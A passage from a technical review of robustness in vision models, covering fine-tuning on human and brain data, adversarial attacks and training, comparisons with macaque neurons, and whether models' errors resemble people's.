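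The human data come from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. Each participant saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The data cover too few pictures to fine-tune a large model directly, and doing so usually made the model worse at classifying other images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a second model as a teacher:

1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large transformer trained on captioned web images, and fitted a linear transformation of its features to the human judgements. It then matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2%. The limit set by disagreement between people is about 66.7%.
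2. They used the transformed features to sort ImageNet's pictures into clusters, and drew ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. They fine-tuned other models to reproduce the teacher's judgements on these sets.

For three pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

p(i, j) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

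where S is the similarity of two pictures' features. The student has to match all three probabilities, so it also learns how close each decision was. The total loss is

total loss = mismatch with the teacher + λ × (distance from the pretrained weights)²

The second term keeps the student close to its original weights, so that it doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining.

The students included ImageNet classifiers of three sizes and several models pretrained on larger collections, including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's features and tested it on unusual images. Average accuracy across the models rose by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, 1.4 on ImageNet-R and 5.6 on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that models often misclassify. It also rose on all four BREEDS tests, where the training and test images show different varieties of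 the same class, such as different breeds of dog.

The averages obscure poorer results for the strongest models. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and the effect on the newer SigLIP2 across the out-of-distribution tests was negligible or harmful. CLIP, which is weaker than SigLIP, generally gained more. A prior that reduces the need for training data would produce this pattern. But the teacher was also a SigLIP model, which alone might explain why the SigLIP students gained less.

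The appendix lists 34.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C for an ImageNet classifier and 72.3% for a fine-tuned one, but the two figures were probably not calculated in the same way. The lower figure comes from another group's survey, and a gain of 38 points doesn't fit an average gain of 1.8.

### What the human judgements contributed

Fine-tuning a weaker model to imitate a stronger one can help even if the stronger one has no human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with the original teacher, which had not been adjusted to the human judgements. The table shows how often three students then agreed with people about the odd one out, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

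| Student | Before fine-tuning | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

For the two models with larger pretraining sets, nearly all of the improvement depended on the human judgements. But in classification, when the models had to learn new classes from a single example each, most of the gain remained without the judgements. The judgements still helped in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, and their small average advantage was statistically significant.

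Muttenthaler and colleagues reported this classification control only for learning from one example, so the gains on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R could also come mostly from the teacher. The human data clearly made the models' similarity judgements more humanlike, but it is unknown how much the data added to robustness.

This also may not count as a biological prior, because the judgements reflect what people know about objects, such as that a lizard is an animal, rather than how the retina or V1 processes light. Such knowledge might help more with an unfamiliar breed of dog than with fog, which fits the results.

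### Fine-tuning can undo robustness

Any prior added by fine-tuning has to overcome a possible side effect of fine-tuning itself. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured this with eight test sets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch. They fine-tuned a model on one set, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each set. The measure is

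robustness change = average accuracy after fine-tuning − average accuracy before

The models pretrained on the most data lost the most robustness. Before this fine-tuning, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on two billion captioned web images averaged 61.5% on the eight sets, compared with 57.8% for one pretrained on ImageNet-21k with strong augmentation. After ordinary fine-tuning on the small sets, the web-trained model was less robust than the other. Models pretrained on 400 million web images had the same problem, but one pretrained on 100 million did not. The supervised models in the study didn't have it either, so the type of pretraining may matter as well as the amount.

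Some methods limit the damage. Training only the final layer worked best for the model trained on two billion images. For a model trained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 1.3 points, while averaging the weights of the original and several fine-tuned versions raised it by 3.9 points. Muttenthaler and colleagues penalized distance from the pretrained weights, which may offer similar protection.

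This side effect makes it hard to judge a biological prior by comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model scores 70% on corrupted images, 67% after fine-tuning on brain recordings, and 64% after the same fine-tuning on shuffled recordings. The model scores three points higher with the real recordings than with the shuffled ones, but a user would be better off not fine-tuning it. With a weaker model, the three scores might be 60%, 65% and 65%, in which case fine-tuning helps but the brain data add nothing.

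A fair study therefore needs to compare against both the original model and a control trained with the same images, number of steps and learning rate but without the biological signal. The usual control uses shuffled targets, but these may harm a good model by training it to treat similar images as different. Targets computed from the pixels, as in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, would be a useful second control because they keep some real structure.

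### Did anyone measure robustness after brain fine-tuning?

Recent work on fine-tuning large models with brain recordings has mostly had goals other than robustness. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S and measured brain alignment and clean accuracy, with a shuffled control. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted nine much larger models, with 4.7 to 104 billion weights, to fMRI recordings of four people watching the television series *Friends*. These models process video, sound and text together.

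They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. For a table of 768 by 768 weights, the correction is the product of two narrow tables, 768 by 16 and 16 by 768, so it has 24,576 trainable values instead of 589,824. Keeping most of the model frozen reduces the computing resources needed for training and limits how far a small set of recordings can change the model.

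LoRA improved the prediction of brain activity in all nine models. With a simple linear readout on one of them, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose from 0.287 to 0.322 on a new season of *Friends* and from 0.187 to 0.222 on unfamiliar films. Ying and colleagues call the films an out-of-distribution test, but the score measures how well the model predicts brain activity and doesn't show whether it classifies a foggy photograph more accurately.

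Guo and colleagues measured robustness in an earlier study, but they tested ResNet-50 under adversarial attack. It is still unknown whether brain recordings make a web-pretrained transformer more accurate on corrupted images or under domain shift.

### Patch size, pooling and normalization

Ordinary design choices can also change how a model handles noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet test images with added random noise. Models tended to hold their rank better if they had larger filters or patches in the first layer, took smaller input images, or were supervised transformers rather than CLIP models. In separate experiments with ResNet-50, average pooling worked better than max pooling.

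This is mostly because averaging reduces noise. If n neighbouring values have independent noise with variance σ², their average has noise with variance σ²/n. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so it tends to select responses that noise has raised. Kim and colleagues proved that, with smooth first-layer filters, the noise passed on can fall with the square of the filter's width, so doubling the width can cut it to about a quarter.

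The researchers ranked the models with and without noise and treated a rise in rank as a sign of robustness. This can mislead, because a model can rise in rank and still be less accurate on noisy pictures. Changing ViT-B's patches from 16 to 32 pixels produced one of the largest rises but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures from 62.2% to 58.4%. The model rose mainly because it ranked so low without noise. The evidence on image size is better. One version of ViT-B/16 scored 60.9% on noisy pictures at 224 pixels and 54.9% at 384, although it was more accurate on clean pictures at the larger size.

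The evidence is most direct for pooling, because Kim and colleagues changed only the pooling and retrained the network. On noisy test images from five small datasets, average pooling beat max pooling by 0.7 points (birds) to 15.8 points (aircraft).

Their explanation for CLIP is normalization, in which a model subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. CLIP divides by a smaller number than many supervised transformers do, which can make the same noise up to 1.91 times as large. But this only raises an upper limit on the model's sensitivity. A network can learn smaller weights to compensate, and CLIP models also differ in data and training.

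These findings matter for V1 front ends because adding one also changes several ordinary features of the network. The VOneBlock has much wider filters than a ResNet's first layer and also replaces its max pooling. Either change could help with noise even if the filters weren't modeled on biology. These changes can't be the full explanation, though, because Barbulescu and colleagues tested uniformly sampled filters that brought the same changes and gave no gain on corrupted images. In a transformer, which has no max pooling to replace, a fair control would be a front end with ordinary smoothing filters of the same width.

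### The experiment that is still missing

No one appears to have published a test of robustness in a web-pretrained model with a V1 or retinal filter bank at the front. The closest work is by Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, who gave DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, a new first stage based on the retina and V1. It takes many samples near the centre of gaze and fewer towards the edge. The density of samples along a line from the centre is proportional to

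M(r) = 1 / (r + a)

where r is the distance from the centre in degrees and a sets how quickly the density falls. With a = 0.5, M is 2 at the centre and 0.125 at 7.5 degrees, so the samples are 16 times as far apart there. Because the samples no longer form a square grid, Blauch and colleagues built a new patch embedding that groups each point with its nearest neighbours. They then used LoRA to adapt the pretrained layers to it.

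The adapted models were nearly as accurate as full-resolution models while using less computation, and did better than models with the same number of evenly spaced samples. The work aimed to improve efficiency, so these results don't show whether the models are more robust. The new stage also copies only the visual system's sampling pattern, without the fixed edge filters, contrast normalization or neural noise tested in VOneNets and EVNets.

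But *FOVI* does show that a pretrained transformer can accept a very different first stage without a second round of web-scale pretraining. The same approach could attach a VOneBlock or the EVNets' model of the retina and thalamus to DINOv3. A convincing study would compare at least four models:

- the original model
- the model with the biological front end, adapted with LoRA
- the model with a new but ordinary patch embedding, adapted in the same way
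- the model with fixed smoothing filters of the same width, also adapted in the same way

The third model would show how much the adaptation itself reduces robustness, and the fourth would show whether the details of V1 matter. The tests should include LAION-C as well as ImageNet-C, because ImageNet-C's distortions are already common on the web. Researchers could test the developmental visual diet on pretrained models in a similar way.

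## 2022 to 2026: adversarial robustness of large models with and without biology

Biological front ends gave their largest gains under adversarial attack, and most of those gains remained with strong augmentation. Larger pretraining sets also helped much less against attacks than against fog or blur. Attacks are therefore a good test of whether biological priors still help large models. The comparison has to include undefended large models and networks trained on adversarial images.

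### CLIP without a defence

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a large version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. Adversarial attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 0%. Its accuracy also fell to 0% on five related test sets, including ImageNet-R, where it had been 89.1% without an attack.

Defences can be more effective when the attack budget is smaller. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a "counterattack" that uses CLIP's own image encoder to compute a further change to each picture before classifying it. Against ten steps of PGD at 1/255, this raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 36.5 points across a range of datasets and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 1.8 points. At 4/255, every model in the comparison scored very low. The gain at 1/255 would also have to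 hold against an attacker who plans for the counterattack.

Pretraining on larger datasets gave transformers little protection against adversarial attacks. Even with perturbations limited to 1/255, none of the transformers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked reached 25% accuracy. EVResNet50, which has a biologically inspired front end, reached 38.8% at the same limit, though the attacks differed.

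### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over θ: the sum over all pictures of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any change δ within the budget]

Here x is the picture and y its label. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch to find a damaging δ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so using three roughly quadruples the computing needed for training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

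In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list results for four such networks that they used in an experiment with human participants. All four were trained against three-step PGD at 4/255. The table shows their accuracy at that budget, with EVResNet50 for comparison.

| Network | Clean images | Many-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
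| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| EVResNet50, no adversarial training | 70.4% | 3.0% | – |

Swin-L is a large transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. The differences among the first four rows reflect training as well as architecture, because ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the others.

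The EVResNet50 figure comes from Piper and colleagues, who used 64 steps of PGD and a different sample of images. Neither difference can explain a gap of about 40 points or more. A stronger attack could only lower EVResNet50's score, and the other figures, which come from 1,000 random test images, have a sampling error of about three points either way.

The front end needs no adversarial images in training, which saves a lot of computing, but it preserves clean accuracy only somewhat better than adversarial training does. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points on clean images. EVResNet50 loses 5.0 points. Some of the 8.5-point loss may reflect other differences in training, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from published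 sources.

The front end helps substantially when the attack budget is one pixel-value step or less, but it's hard to see why an attacker would stop there. Someone who can change a file's pixel values by one step can also change them by four, and a person is unlikely to notice either change. Adversarial training also did much better than the VOneBlock at small budgets in Shah and Raj's comparison.

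### A billion pictures, attacked during training

Until 2024, cost kept most adversarial training to fairly small networks and datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues made it cheaper with a method called AdvXL, which trains in two stages:

1. A long first stage uses pictures of 112 by 112 pixels and one-step attacks.
2. A short second stage uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and three-step attacks.

Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter as many patches to process. In a trial with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, using small images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by 75% and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on clean images and 2.0 points under a 20-step attack. Without the second stage, accuracy under attack dropped from 52.5% to 39.3%.

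Web pictures have captions instead of class labels, so the method uses a fixed text encoder already trained to match captions with pictures. The attacker tries to make a picture match the wrong caption, and the image encoder is trained to resist these attacks. The largest model, with a billion weights and trained on more than a billion pictures, reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but under L2 attacks it also beat earlier networks trained the same way by about 14 points.

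Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks, which made the networks robust to new mask shapes but not to new colours.

RobustBench's ImageNet ranking is out of date. When Bunzel read it in July 2026, its newest entry was from 2024 and its best score was 62.12%, so AdvXL's 71.0% was missing. The top model was a Swin-L with MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 ranking, another MeanSparse network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that accounts for MeanSparse. The ImageNet score might also fall under such an attack.

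Developers can also fine-tune an existing CLIP model on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images, which takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared two such methods, TeCoA and FARE, with their own model, ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially on web images from the start. The attack budget in the table is 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-A, clean |
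|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 76.6% | 89.1% | 77.5% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 35.4% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 23.7% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA | 42.5% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 19.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 60.0% | 74.8% | 91.3% | 46.1% |

The fine-tuned models became more resistant to attack but lost much of what they had gained from web-scale pretraining. TeCoA hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by more than 50 points. A few points of that drop are due to the fine-tuned models taking slightly smaller images than the CLIP in the first row.

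ΔCLIP avoided the loss on ImageNet-R but not the one on ImageNet-A. It is also a larger network than the other three and was trained on more images, half of them with machine-written captions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of starting adversarial training early.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on adversarially perturbed web images paired with their captions. With only 100,000 pairs, a ViT-B/16 averaged 33.6% accuracy under AutoAttack across 14 datasets, better than with earlier fine-tuning methods. The perturbation budget was 1/255, so the result doesn't show robustness at 4/255.

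The image encoder also affects the robustness of chatbots that take pictures as input. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders in LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model. With CLIP as the encoder, an attack at 4/255 cut the score for captioning photographs from 121.3 to 12.9. With the largest AdvXL encoder, the score fell only from 108.4 to 95.5. But replacing CLIP with AdvXL lowered the score on questions about text in unaltered pictures from 42.9 to 22.6.

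More compute keeps improving adversarial training, at least on small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used scaling curves to choose network and dataset sizes, trained mostly on synthetic images, and set a record accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues describe its curves as levelling off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too. This leaves less room for improvement than the gap to 100% suggests.

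### How robust are a monkey's neurons?

People who borrow from the brain to resist attacks usually assume that the brain resists them better than any network does. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this by attacking neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT). (The EEG study described earlier is by a different Guo.)

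An attacker normally follows a network's gradients, and a brain doesn't supply any. The team built a network that imitated 21 recording sites in IT and attacked that instead:

1. They connected an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 21 outputs, one for each site.
2. For each site, they used PGD to find the small change to a picture that should alter the site's response the most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each and recorded the responses.
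4. They retrained the network on those responses and repeated the procedure the next day with new pictures.

They continued for six days. On the last day, the smallest attacks moved the real responses 2.7 times as far as on the second. The measure was

sensitivity = largest change in response / standard deviation of responses to unaltered pictures

which puts neurons and network units on the same scale. Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The imitation of IT was imperfect, so a better attack might have moved the neurons further, whereas the team had full access to the artificial networks. The true comparison can therefore only be less favourable to the monkey.

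The team kept the attacks small by limiting their L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a norm of √3, or about 1.73, and changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives about 6.1. At a norm of 1, people judging whether an altered picture matched the original were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a norm slightly above 2.5, altered pictures from the category a site responded to least could produce as strong a response as pictures from the category it responded to most.

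*A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, by Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), accepts the experiment but disputes what it implies about vision. They argue that a system can be robust even if its single neurons aren't, and can be fragile even if they are. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 sites. An attack that moves one site by two standard deviations moves the average by only 0.02 standard deviations. But tiny shifts in thousands of robust units can add up to a wrong answer if they all favour the same class, just as tiny changes to thousands of pixels can.

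This objection is correct, and it rules out the conclusion that monkeys see no more robustly than adversarially trained networks, but Guo, Lee and colleagues had not settled on that conclusion. They suggested that either primate recognition is less robust than people think or later processing corrects the errors of single neurons. The monkey only had to keep its eyes still, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have misidentified a dog. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that it wouldn't have, which is likely.

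If neural regularization made a network copy these IT sites perfectly, the network's units should be far less sensitive than those of an ordinary network and about as sensitive as those of an adversarially trained one. That fits the finding by Dapello, Kar and colleagues that matching IT improves robustness, but it gives little reason to expect matching IT to beat adversarial training. Whatever extra protection the brain has may come from how it combines many neurons, which a recording of a few dozen sites captures poorly.

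### Are brain-like models harder to attack?

Across 30 CNNs, the VOneNet team found a correlation of 0.85 between how well a model predicted V1 responses and how well it resisted weak attacks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) looked for such a link in a broader set of 118 models. The study used scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score and ran AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 pixel step.

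They averaged the benchmarks in three groups. Neural benchmarks compare models with brain recordings, behavioural ones compare them with human responses, and engineering ones measure performance on tasks such as recognizing distorted pictures. For each average, the table shows the largest share of the variation in robust accuracy that it explained, and the square root of that share, which is the size of the implied correlation.

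| Benchmarks | Variation explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 0.36 |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.27 |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.52 |

The link between behavioural similarity and robustness was statistically significant only at the smallest perturbation budget. At the two larger budgets, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness. A model's average resemblance to people or monkeys is therefore a poor predictor of its adversarial robustness.

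Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness. Among the best were those for V1 and V2 responses to textures, which agrees with the earlier V1 result, and the shape-bias benchmarks, which use pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The shape-bias benchmarks give higher scores to models that follow shape, so their correlation links robustness with a preference for shape, although Hoak and colleagues describe the successful benchmarks as measures of a preference for texture. Adversarial training increases both robustness and the preference for shape, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

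Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOneNets, the models most relevant to biological priors, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that earlier work may have overstated these networks' robustness, but a failed attack is weak evidence for that. Su and Kempe also had trouble with AutoAttack on noisy networks, and the VOneNet team found that most of the robustness gain remained after they switched the noise off. Results from the 118 models can show whether resemblance to the brain predicts robustness in general, but not whether a V1 front end provides it.

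Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, asked the reverse question, whether robust networks are more like the brain. Their measure considers only information that helps to tell two classes apart. For cars and planes, for example, they find the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separates the two, which gives each picture a score for how strongly the responses indicate "plane". They do the same with a network's features and correlate the two sets of scores within each class. A high correlation means that the plane pictures with the lowest "plane" scores from the monkey's neurons also tend to have the lowest scores from the network.

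Noise lowers any such correlation, so they divide it by a measure of reliability:

corrected correlation = correlation between monkey and network / √(monkey's reliability × network's reliability)

Reliability is the correlation between results from two halves of the same neurons or units. For example, if the raw correlation were 0.2, the monkey's reliability 0.5 and the network's 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.2 / √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.30.

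The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques that saw 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

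Adversarial training made networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Larger datasets didn't help either, and among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less like the monkeys (correlation −0.70).

This seems to contradict Gokce and Schrimpf, who found that adversarial training improved brain alignment, but the two measures capture different things. Brain alignment counts anything in a network that helps predict a neuron's response, including information about position or texture that is irrelevant to the class. A network could improve on that measure while its evidence for "car" or "plane" stayed as unlike a monkey's as before. With only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, the exact values are uncertain, but a difference between 0.57 and 0.27 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

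### Using both in one model

No published study seems to combine a biological prior with adversarial training of a web-scale model. The closest is by Berrios and Deza, whose adversarially trained transformer came to resemble visual area V4 but had no biological component and was pretrained only on ImageNet.

Combining a noisy front end with adversarial training would take much more computation. The VOneNet and EVNet papers averaged the attacker's gradient over ten draws of the noise at each step in testing. Doing this during training with three-step attacks would take about 31 passes through the network per image, compared with four for ordinary adversarial training. Using a single draw would take less computation, but the network would then train against weaker attacks. Evaluation would also be harder, because AutoAttack is unreliable on noisy networks.

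Removing the noise would solve both problems, but it would also remove most of the front end's benefit under attack, leaving a small gain on corrupted images. That gain could still be useful because adversarial training can lower accuracy on corrupted images, as it did for the ResNet-50 in the VOneNet study. A noise-free front end might recover part of that loss while adversarial training defends against attacks.

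## 2023 to 2026: whether larger models make the mistakes people make

Web-scale data and adversarial training reduce a model's errors, but two models with 95% accuracy can still fail on quite different images. Which images a model fails on matters to anyone supervising it, because people can only plan around failures they can anticipate.

### Errors that a person can see coming

Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 photographs, and a person has time to check 100 of the photographs. The person will probably pick the ones that look hardest. If the model's errors resemble people's, the person might find about 40 of the 50. If the errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, the person will find five on average and miss the other 45.

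*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) says that a person working with a model needs a function that marks each input as one the model will get right or wrong. Real users build a rough version from limited experience. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this, and they never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. Someone who has watched a model recognize trucks in fog may therefore trust it with drawings too.

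People who learn an AI's weakness can work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers gave the AI hidden faults. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this lured the enemy out of that corner. The study suggests that a simple, consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but less predictable one.

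None of this shows that people predict humanlike errors better than other errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) argues that people do, but doesn't test the claim. The idea is plausible, because a person who finds a picture difficult can take that as a warning that the model may get it wrong too. A direct test would take two equally accurate models, one with more humanlike errors than the other, and ask people to guess which pictures each gets wrong.

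### Errors that a person can correct

There is also a case for models whose errors differ from ours, because a person may be able to correct them. If a model fails on pictures that people also find hard, a person may know that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. They can take another photograph or ask someone else, but they can't correct the label from the picture alone.

The best accuracy that a person and a model can reach together, if someone always picks the right answer when either has it, is

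best joint accuracy = 1 − share of images that both get wrong

Suppose each is right on 80% of images. The table shows how the limit falls as their errors become more alike.

| Error consistency | Both wrong | Best joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how people and CNNs classified 4,800 images, many of them noisy. The correlation between two observers' confidence in each label was estimated at about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two CNNs, and only about 0.4 for a person and a CNN. Mixed pairs were therefore often more accurate than two people or two CNNs, though this advantage could disappear when one partner was much weaker, as sometimes happened with AlexNet. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023)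 also found that adding a person raised a model's best possible joint accuracy more than adding a second model did, even when the person was the less accurate partner.

That limit is hard to reach because the team doesn't know which answer is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models on 3,957 text tasks related to supervising AI. Groups of three people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the tasks, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The best automatic methods for choosing scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the two. Showing people the model's suggestions didn't help either, and on tasks the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

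Text tasks may differ from image classification, but in both it is hard to know which answer to trust. A model whose errors differ from people's is more useful as a second opinion when a person examines every image, while one with humanlike errors is more useful when a person can check only a few.

### More accurate networks, worse models of IT

Early studies found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also better predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT), which suggested that improving accuracy alone would make models more brain-like. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed. Among 104 networks on the Brain-Score platform, the more accurate recent ones predicted IT responses less well in all three sets of recordings.

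To find out why, Linsley and colleagues used recordings that show which parts of a picture a neuron responds to. The recordings covered 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 pictures, shown many times in different positions so that every part of a picture fell within view of the recorded neurons. The researchers then tested how well 135 networks predicted the resulting maps of activity.

The trade-off appeared again. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to surroundings that usually go with a face, whereas the best-matching units in highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background. Extra training data, transformers, training without labels and adversarial training all failed to remove the mismatch. In one of the paper's examples, a ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. This supports a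 weaker claim than the paper's title, because the extra ten points of accuracy brought no benefit but did no harm.

Their remedy, the *neural harmonizer*, uses data from people instead of neurons. In a game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of pictures that matter for recognizing the object. The harmonizer calculates how strongly each pixel influences the network's answer and compares this map with the human one:

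total loss = classification loss + λ × (difference between the network's map and people's map, summed over several levels of blur)

Before the comparison, it rescales both maps to the same mean and spread and ignores negative values. About 200,000 ImageNet pictures had human maps, and the other pictures contributed only to the classification loss. (The full formula also has a standard penalty on large weights.)

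Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, from VGG-16 to the transformer-based MaxViT. In both monkeys, these networks on average predicted IT responses significantly better than the best of the other networks. Because the architectures stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training data and objective caused much of the mismatch. But the recordings came from regions selected for their response to faces, and 28 pictures are a small sample of what IT responds to.

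Gokce and Schrimpf later found that brain alignment levels off with scale rather than falling. Linsley and colleagues had compared finished public models by their ImageNet accuracy, so the decline they found could have come from differences in how developers trained the most accurate models. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks and varied the amount of data and computing, which makes their result the better guide to the effect of scale itself. Neither study gives a reason to expect that scale alone will produce a close match to IT.

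A closer match to inferior temporal cortex (IT) also wouldn't guarantee humanlike errors. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of similarity to people or monkeys across 80 models. The average correlation between two measures was only 0.198, and some brain measures were negatively correlated with behavioural measures. In a smaller set of 42 models, similarity to human importance maps, which the harmonizer trains models to match, had no significant correlation with any other measure. With so few models and a strict statistical threshold, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation.

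### Distortions ordered by how hard people find them

To compare errors directly, researchers need pictures that are hard enough to cause some. But a blur of ten pixels and a contrast of 10% aren't on the same scale, so a model may look unlike people only because one distortion was harder than another. Xu and colleagues addressed this in March 2026 by measuring every distortion by its effect on people. They used the human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected in 2021, covering 14 kinds of test image. The score is

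score = (mean L on distorted images − mean L on clean images) / standard deviation of L on clean images

where L = ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]. This transformation spreads out accuracies near 100%, which would otherwise bunch together. On clean images, L had a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 70%, L is 0.85 and the score is −4.6. At 50% accuracy, the score is −7.6. A blur and a loss of contrast with the same score are equally hard for people, however different they look.

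The scores fell into four groups: almost no effect, a moderate effect ("near"), a severe effect ("far"), and an effect so severe that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the last group when they ranked the models, because guesses can't show whether models and people see images in the same way.

One study compared 31 models with people, using error consistency and a stricter measure called misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement covers only images that both observers get wrong, and measures whether they chose the same wrong label more often than chance would produce. The study then divided each model's scores by the scores from comparing two people with each other.

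| Difficulty for people | Families closest to people | Family furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and CNNs | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers | CNNs |

The vision-language models, such as CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on pictures with text, were the most consistently humanlike, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other. CNNs' errors became less humanlike as distortions grew more severe, and under strong blur and noise their error consistency with people was close to zero. Averaging over all levels of severity would have hidden this change.

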